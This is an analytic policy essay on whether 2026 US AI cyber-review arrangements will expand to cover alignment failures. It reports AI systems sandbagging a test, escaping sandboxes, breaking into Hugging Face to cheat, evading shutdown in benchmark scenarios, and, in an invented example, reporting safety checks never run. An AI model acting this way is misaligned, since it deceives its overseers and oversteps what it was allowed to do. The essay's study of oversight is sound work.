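# Does AI oversight set up for cybersecurity come to cover alignment failures?

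## What is an alignment failure, and why might a cybersecurity review miss it?

Governments have begun to examine the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, around the time companies release them. In the United States, this examination began with one concern, hacking. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework for assessing how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished the framework on time. A public body's charter is the statute, order or agreement that sets out its purpose and powers. Security-chartered review is government examination of AI models for the stated purpose of protecting against attack, above all cyberattack.

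AI safety researchers also worry about alignment failures, which need no attacker. In an alignment failure, an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, sometimes by deceiving them or acting beyond its permissions. Whether a review built around hacking will come to cover alignment failures depends partly on how much the two subjects have in common, which is less than the news of 2026 might suggest.

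### Deception, overstepping and the wrong goal

Philosophers define misalignment differently. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales locate misalignment in an agent's goals, while Joe Carlsmith locates it in behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. The definitions all involve goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want, a broad description that most AI systems probably meet now and then. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a two-part primer from a Washington think tank, therefore places misalignment on a range from honest mistakes, such as an invented citation, to lasting hostile objectives, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. The cases that now concern overseers fall between these extremes and are of roughly three kinds.

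The first is deception, which the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a rulebook for developers of general-purpose models, defines as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This includes a model detecting that it is being tested and deliberately underperforming, which has happened in experiments. CSIS describes one by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model reasoned that it should get only some of the answers right.

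Action beyond permission mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) offers a workable test, under which an action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. Clumsy or unsuccessful actions still count as aligned. An OpenAI model described by Fortune (2026) would fail this test. It was told to post some benchmark results to an internal Slack channel, but it got round the restrictions of its test environment to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub.

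A third kind of alignment failure is the pursuit of unintended goals. In training, developers often reward a model for something measurable that stands in for what they care about. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code or just to make the tests pass, and nobody can tell which it has learned while the two coincide. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use the term "goal misgeneralization" for the case where a model competently pursues an objective that succeeded in training but does harm in a new setting. This kind of failure is the hardest to spot from outside. It also often causes the other two, since an agent with the wrong goal may overstep its permissions to reach it and then misreport what it did.

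### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. A typical example from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with its British counterpart. The centre, part of the standards agency NIST, opened as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and is now CAISSI. One of the tests in the assessment, ExploitBench, measures how often a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. A higher success rate means only that the model is more capable.

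A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines this informally by contrasting what a model "can do" with what it "tends to do", a distinction that affects how testers design the test. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put models to work in 35 simulated office jobs, each with an inbox, some tools and two or three deliberately trivial tasks. While working, the agent comes across a threat, such as its own planned shutdown, and an opportunity to do something improper about it. Nobody points out the threat or the opportunity. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on ten models and had another AI model grade the conduct. Rates of misaligned behaviour differed by up to 62 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 close to zero and two Gemini models the highest. The researchers did not measure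 how well the agents did the tasks.

The two kinds of test also differ in their mathematics. The usual model of a capability, borrowed from educational testing, makes the chance of success on a task

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a propensity needs a curve with two sides:

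P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the bottom and top of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both miss the best option.

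A regulator can set a threshold on the first curve and review every model above it. The US scheme identifies its "covered frontier models" this way, as those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A single threshold would not work on the second curve, because an agent with too much initiative wanders off its task and one with too little stops to ask permission for everything.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also found that models with similar capabilities can have different tendencies, and that measuring both predicts performance better than measuring either alone. However, the four tendencies they tested were mild, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. AM-Bench tests behavior closer to what worries people, but it did not compare models of matched skill. Neither study compares models that are equally good at hacking but behave differently, so this section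 has to use a hypothetical case.

### An invented example

Everything in this example is made up, including the threshold. A benchmark has 100 hacking tasks. In each one, a model must break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden string of characters, which a program checks. Model A and Model B each retrieve 60 of the strings, so both score 60%.

Testers then give each model 1,000 ordinary jobs with clear limits, such as checking one server for flaws and touching no other. Model A stays on its assigned task every time, while Model B leaves it in 30 runs, usually because a neighbouring machine holds something useful. The benchmark correctly rates the two as equal in hacking skill, but a company running 10,000 such jobs a day should expect Model B to leave its task about 300 times a day. Model A could also leave its task sometimes, because zero departures in 1,000 runs shows only, with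 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or 30 a day.

Model C is bad at hacking and scores 15%. The imaginary government reviews only models that score above 50%, so Model C goes on sale without a review. It tests software for a hospital supplier, and in one job out of 20 it reports safety checks that it never ran. The reviewers don't discover this because they never examine the model.

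These two gaps need different fixes. Reviewers already review Model B, and could catch it by reading the logs of its actions as well as its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for doing this, noting that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. If Model B behaves on the benchmark as it does at work, 100 runs have about a 95% chance of containing at least one departure. Reading logs would not help with Model C, because catching it would require a different threshold for review or a different reason to look.

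It is unclear how many real models resemble Model C. Developers train frontier models heavily on code, and a model capable enough to deceive people well can probably also hack fairly well. A cyber threshold may therefore cover most of the models that matter, but because of their hacking ability rather than their alignment. That overlap would be lucky, and it could weaken as companies build specialised systems.

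### Where the two subjects meet

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being asked to, it commits both a security breach and an alignment failure. The second part of the CSIS primer cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, as an early real case. During an internal test of their hacking skill, models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Fortune also describes an episode from April in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped its sandbox after researchers had instructed it to try. That escape showed the same sort of skill, but it was not in itself an alignment failure, because the model was doing what people had asked.

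Each subject also includes cases that the other does not. A model that follows a criminal's instructions to write an attack is a security problem but not an alignment failure. In October 2026, US agencies adopted the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that breach its operator's limits ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's term). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) explains in a footnote that a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source in a control incident. The agencies call the two "not coextensive" and give examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission.

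### Foothold or lock-in

The foothold thesis is the expectation that oversight set up for cybersecurity will widen to cover alignment failures. The argument for it is largely practical. Cyber review gives a government early access to new models, secure computers to run them on, staff who can follow what an agent did, and companies that are used to handing over their models. These are the parts of oversight that take the most resources to set up, and a propensity evaluation needs all of them. Reviewers also have reasons to examine alignment even if they don't care about it for its own sake. Someone investigating an agent that broke into a system without being told to has to ask why it did so. A low score on a hacking test also shows little if the model may have held back on purpose, so a reviewer interested only in cyberattacks still has a reason to study deception.

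According to the lock-in thesis, a security charter will keep oversight narrow and crowd out anything broader. A charter shapes whom an agency hires, what its threshold measures and which mistakes it gets blamed for. People hired to stop intrusions will tend to see a security vulnerability, and can mistake patching it for fixing the underlying problem. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face affair cited by CSIS, OpenAI found weeks before the breach that its models were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. The company patched the vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their channel. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly judge conventional cybersecurity safeguards essential but possibly insufficient against an AI system that escapes human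 oversight. The argument for crowding out is that once officials can point to a working programme of AI tests, political demand for a second one fades. By CSIS's account, policymakers already know less about misalignment than about misuse.

Both camps can accept that cybersecurity reviewers will encounter alignment failures, which would be hard to deny after July 2026. They disagree about the failures that involve no break-in, such as the unauthorised payment or Model C's false reports. The foothold thesis is right if reviewing alignment failures that involve a break-in leads reviewers to cover these others too, and the lock-in thesis is right if they cover only the break-ins.

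### Five degrees of coverage

"Expansion" could mean anything from a footnote to a veto, so the word needs a scale. A security-chartered body expands when it moves up one or more of these steps for alignment failures:

1. Mention in guidance: an official document names alignment failure as something developers should guard against.
2. Defined incident category: an official definition lets people sort a given event in or out.
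3. Routine testing: government evaluators run propensity evaluations on new models as a matter of course, beyond the occasional study.
4. Binding duty: the law obliges developers to test for alignment failures, report them or reduce them.
5. Power to delay or bar release: a public body can hold back or withdraw a model because of how it tends to behave.

Better hacking tests do not count. The agencies' voluntary October guidance reaches the first two steps. Europe's rules provide an example of the upper steps, although they did not start from a security charter. Companies that sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, including a case where the model copies out its own weights (the numbers that make it up). The European Commission's enforcement powers, which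 include recalling a model, begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A government can also skip steps. For example, it may have the power to block a release, which is the fifth step, but no findings to justify using it because it has never tested a model for deception.

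## What may the US government examine under its 2026 cybersecurity charter?

Two documents set out what the US government may look for in a new AI model. Executive Order 14409 created the cyber review and put security agencies in charge of it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, works from an older and somewhat wider remit. Neither document mentions alignment failure, although the centre's remit comes closer to covering it. In the summer of 2026, officials also acted toward AI companies in ways that neither document provides for.

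### The order, clause by clause

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. It opens with a commitment to harden government and private systems "against external threats". Section 2 sets a series of 30-day deadlines, including one for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue directives for civilian federal networks and one for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws.

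Section 3 covers the review of AI models. Clause (a) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The director of the NSA then makes "such a determination", which, read strictly, means setting the threshold. Just Security's legal analysis, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, takes it to mean that the NSA also decides whether each model passes. Under either reading, an intelligence agency makes the decision, based only on models' hacking ability.

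Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. It can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be taking part. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Just Security points out that press accounts of a 30-day review before public release missed this. Because the framework covers models "under development", reviewers could get access early. That would help anyone studying alignment failures, since a model can misbehave inside its developer's own network before it has any customers, as OpenAI's models did in July.

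Clause (c) does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not forbid one either. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to section 3. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The order therefore did not change export control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to take two models off the market.

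Section 4 makes it a priority for the attorney general to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into computers. AI agents appear in this section only as tools that a criminal uses.

### Ninety days, then thirty

An earlier draft gave the agencies 90 days for testing, CyberScoop reported in May, when Trump postponed the signing hours before the planned announcement. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the draft with the signed order and found two notable differences. The signed order cut the testing period to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The argument seems to have been about how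 long the government could examine a model, and hardly at all about what it could look for. A longer period would have left more time for slow tests of behaviour, but nothing in BGR's comparison suggests that the draft provided for any.

The signed order also has large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It doesn't define "trusted partner" either. Just Security found no limit on how long the partners' early access may last, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The order also has no rule for what happens if testers find something alarming or haven't finished when the 30 days run out. In the Brennan Center's reading, a developer could apparently go ahead with the release but might face legal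 and financial consequences.

The order's main gap for alignment is that no clause mentions deception, unauthorised action by a model, or a model's goals. The Congressional Research Service places the order within an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security, which means protection from threats such as cyberattacks. NSPM-11, a memorandum that Trump issued three days after the order, comes closer to covering alignment by requiring national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agent that ignored its instructions would presumably fail that standard. However, the standard covers only the systems those agencies adopt, so it gives nobody a reason to examine other models.

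### The Commerce centre's wider remit

CAISI began with a different purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order established it as the AI Safety Institute, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but the institute survived.

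That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new remit. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". One of the six tasks the statement lists is to evaluate AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is broader than the executive order, and "such as" leaves room for other risks. But the words "capabilities" and "demonstrable" make the task a poor fit for alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do and where much of the evidence comes from contrived experiments.

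The centre's task of assessing security vulnerabilities, including possible "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", looks more promising. A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might normally write sound code but insert a flaw when a user mentions a certain ministry. Testers can't find this by watching the model do ordinary jobs, so they have to vary the conditions and check whether its behaviour changes in ways it shouldn't. They would use much the same method to look for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, so a team that can find backdoors would already have some of the skills needed.

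The centre's skills apply to alignment failures more easily than its mandate does. The full sentence limits the vulnerabilities to those "arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", such as the Chinese DeepSeek models that the centre evaluated in September 2025. An American model that learned to deceive its testers during ordinary training would fall outside that task, because no adversary made it. Only the statement's introduction might cover such a model, since it refers more loosely to "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from "the U.S. and abroad".

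In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement gives the subject of the testing as "national security-related capabilities and risks" and does not mention backdoors or covert behaviour.

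Microsoft described its own agreement in broader terms. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it writes that it will work with the government on adversarial tests that probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes". The work builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting "compromised models", a phrase that would include models with backdoors and is not limited to foreign models. "Unexpected behaviors" could cover most alignment failures. This wording is probably the clearest basis for examining alignment in the spring 2026 arrangements, but it comes from a company's blog post about research methods, which does not commit anyone to testing every new model for deception. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its own page about the three agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted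 from US government website* (2026).

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, could have access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

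The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and they reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a handful of minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The worry was about what people would do with the models, which in neither account had done anything without instructions.

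Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick told Anthropic that he feared this kind of diversion to China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The department had sent similar letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls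 this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter fit the law poorly in places. The military intelligence rule applies to a set of named countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic problem. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could respond that a rival with enough answers could train an imitation, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that the same rule leaves out compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

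The department's own precedents also counted against it. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, still thought the legal framework was plausible on its face.

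The government backed down before a court had to settle the matter. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls altogether. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the intervening talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was using the word in its everyday sense, which has little to do with what a model pursues. In July the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

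### A request, a secret framework and a quieter testing centre

The government also limited a release without issuing an order. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). It called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework under the executive order. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Officials were deciding who could use a model several weeks before they finished the procedure for testing models.

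*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before their briefing, according to Semafor, which expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described these as revealing only a small part of the framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

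The framework could therefore include tests for deception without the public knowing, but that seems unlikely, because the order doesn't instruct anyone to add such tests and the official description Stanciuc reported was of cybersecurity assessments. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to judge whether the tests are any good.

The Commerce centre, which has the wider remit, was meanwhile losing some of its independence. On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and some people in the administration thought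 the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman responded only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

The pause worried at least one Republican senator, Ted Budd. In a letter released on June 26, he praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the centre keep working alongside it and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His example of useful work was the centre's research on security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, so he was defending open security research rather than asking for alignment testing.

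Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By then the centre had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The three would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre's testers more influence over decisions about AI, though Cairncross, one of the two new managers, is the official responsible for cybersecurity.

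### Licensing in practice

Critics at think tanks on the left and right argue that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later a second company limited its launch on request and waited for approval to go further. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that neither step amounts to licensing by itself, but that a company that has watched what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. Its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval scheme when Trump signed it, and considered the June events proof.

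Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences. This suggests that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available. Many AI safety advocates want the government to have the power to block releases, and the article objects mainly to its use without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process.

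The administration can cite clause (c) of the order and note that companies take part in the framework voluntarily. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the White House also denied, in a social media post, that it was conducting AI model oversight. Sacks defended the June 12 letter by saying that Anthropic had turned down a reasonable request about a specific danger. Lutnick then withdrew the controls after a new evaluation of what he called "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The administration's case has some merit, because a licensing system normally applies to every product of a certain kind, whereas the digital rights group EFF complained that models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary scheme.

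Still, after June a developer would have been unwise to release a very capable model over the government's objections, and in that practical sense the critics are right. But the arrangement lacks the published conditions that usually come with a licence. Because nobody has written down a standard on deception, a developer can't design a model to meet one. However, an official who can ask OpenAI to hold back a model because it hacks too well could also ask because it lied to its testers, without first amending a charter. No official is known to have given such a reason in June or July.

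### The two subjects on the scale

By the end of summer 2026, cyber capability and alignment failure stood far apart on the five degrees of coverage.

| Degree of coverage | Cyber capability | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance | Yes, throughout the order | Barely, in the standard for AI that national security agencies adopt |
| Defined category | Yes, but with a classified threshold | No |
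| Routine testing | Yes, on a voluntary basis | None announced |
| Binding duty | No general duty; one company needed a licence for 18 days | No |
| Power to delay or bar release | One use by order, one by request | No known use |

The second row fits cyber capability only loosely, because a capability is not an incident. The nearest equivalent is the covered frontier model, a category that officials can use to include or exclude models. The government also skipped a step with cyber capability, going from voluntary testing to removing a product without ever imposing a general duty on developers. The agencies' October guidance later moved alignment failure to the second step.

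The entry on routine testing is the least certain, because most of the centre's evaluations are not public and some may have looked at deception, which the Microsoft agreement seems to allow. The last row is more certain. The June 12 letter showed that the Commerce Department could get a model withdrawn within hours, but the department used an export law, on the grounds that foreign military intelligence might use the model. It would not have those grounds just because a model deceived its American customers.

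## Why do some agencies outgrow their charters while others do not?

Some agencies started with a job about as narrow as reviewing AI models for hacking ability and ended up with a much wider one, while others have kept to what their founders intended. Political scientists and lawyers have several explanations, which partly contradict one another and lead to different predictions about what AI reviewers will do next.

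### Four kinds of mission creep

Critics call the expansion of an agency's work mission creep. The Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, defines the term in its glossary entry *Mission Creep* as the growth of an agency's regulation far beyond its original charter, and blames it for higher spending, duplicated work and unjustified power. That definition covers at least four different things. In the invented examples below, reviewers who test models for hacking ability begin to look at how models behave.

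| Kind of change | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in practice | Staff gradually do more than the charter describes, and nobody formally decides that they should | Testers reading the logs of hacking tests start noting unauthorised actions, and after a year every report has a page on them |
| Conversion | Officials turn existing rules to a new purpose without changing the text | The NSA decides that a tendency to hack unprompted counts as a "cyber capability" |
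| Layering | A new law or order adds duties on top of existing ones | The president signs a second order that adds deception tests to the framework |
| New statute | Congress gives the subject a law of its own | An act on dangerous AI behaviour sets its own definitions, duties and penalties |

Mahoney and Thelen use the terms conversion and layering in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. They also write about "drift", but they use the word in a different sense, to mean that nobody updates the rules as the world changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by leaving the electoral map alone while voters moved to the cities. The cyber threshold could drift in this sense too. If officials never raised it, more models would cross it every year until it covered nearly all of them, although the tests would still be about hacking.

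The four kinds also differ in how easy they are to reverse. A new head of testing could end a drift in practice by dropping the extra page. A court can reject a conversion, and a president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Repealing a statute normally takes another act of Congress.

### How remits widen

In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Agriculture Department, persuaded Congress to transfer the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the idea two years earlier and called Pinchot's bureau a fraud. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act did not provide for.

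*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) treats this as a case of bureaucratic autonomy, in which officials do what they want and politicians let them despite preferring something else. Carpenter argues that an autonomous agency needs both a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else can do and support from groups that have little else in common. Pinchot's Forest Service had the support of women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. The Interior Department managed far more land and handed out billions of dollars in pensions, but it mostly did what congressional Republicans and a veterans' organisation wanted.

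If Carpenter is right, AI review will widen once the testers are known for work that nobody else can do and people outside AI safety want more of it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, arguably meets the first condition. It can test unreleased models with their safeguards removed, sometimes in classified settings, which few outside groups can do. But to build a reputation, it also needs people to know about its work. Pinchot's bureau mailed out more than nine million circulars a year, whereas administration officials reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. The NSA is well regarded inside government, but for intelligence work, so it seems unlikely that anyone would ask it to study whether AI office assistants tell the truth.

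Mahoney and Thelen's work is more useful for predicting what form a change will take. They ask whether defenders of the existing rules can block change and how much room people have to interpret those rules.

| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Strong power to block change | Layering | Drift (in their sense) |
| Weak power to block change | Replacement of the old rules | Conversion |

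The cyber review could widen in more than one way. Inside the executive branch, the president can overrule almost anyone who objects, and a secret framework gives officials considerable discretion, so they seem likely to convert the existing review to a new purpose. But the words "advanced cyber capabilities" limit that discretion, which makes a new order more likely. In Congress, many people can block a bill, so the best chance there is probably a new duty added to an existing programme. On this reasoning, any widening in the next year or two would come from the White House or the agencies rather than Congress.

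Conversion can also defeat the purpose of the original rules. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions and weakened them. A company could similarly undermine a vague instruction to test AI models for "unexpected behaviour", for example by using a clean result on a superficial test to argue against a more thorough one.

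American energy regulation shows how much officials can do with a few words in an old law. The Federal Power Act of 1935 requires wholesale electricity rates to be just, reasonable and non-discriminatory. Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, describe how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used this phrase to introduce market prices, spread the cost of new transmission lines and make room for wind power, with little guidance from a deadlocked Congress. The commission acted cautiously, encouraging regional bodies to run the grid but never making states join them, and leaving retail markets largely to the states. In 2014 an appeals court still struck down its rule on paying customers to use less power, but the Supreme Court restored the rule two years later. Freeman and Spence conclude that agencies adapting old laws act strategically and sometimes shrink their own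 jurisdiction to avoid losing in court.

Cyber reviewers who behaved like this would begin with the alignment failures closest to hacking. They might count a model's unprompted break-ins as part of its cyber risk, but ignore a model that fabricates safety checks for a hospital supplier. That guess seems sensible, but the comparison is loose, because "cyber capabilities" has a fairly plain meaning, while "just and reasonable" can cover most things about a price. Deadlock in Congress also matters less here, because a president who wanted alignment tests could order them. It matters more for binding duties on developers, which an order alone can't easily create.

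Courts may let agencies stretch their charters somewhat. Wallach (2013) argues in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks* that judges are more sympathetic to new readings of old laws when Congress has shown that it cannot legislate on a subject, though he warns that the old language will often fit the new problem badly. The Supreme Court has since become less accommodating, and in 2024 it ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

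There is also a democratic objection to stretching a law. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) summarises Adler and Walker's argument that doing so uses a past coalition's work for policies it may never have supported. The reviewer is less worried and thinks reinterpretation can also help policy reflect the wishes of people living now. The coalition behind the AI cyber order is only months old. David Sacks reportedly accepted the order once its testing period was shortened, and he might reasonably object if officials then used that period for something he had never agreed to. Stretching the order could make the next bargain harder to reach.

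Remits can also widen because the equipment is already there. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) examines the use of systems and technologies beyond their original purpose. It defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system is properly for, so gradual that people hardly notice it and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. An essay from the AI Now Institute disputes that this is a departure from the norm, arguing that people find new uses for algorithmic systems all the time because such systems are easy to repurpose.

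Once a government has run a model through hundreds of hacking tasks in a cyber review and stored the logs, it can search them for signs of deception with little extra work. The review would therefore drift into covering alignment through unannounced new analyses of old data, a form of function creep. This would fit the foothold thesis, but developers hand over their models voluntarily, and a company that discovered an undeclared second study might share less next time.

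### Why many agencies stay put

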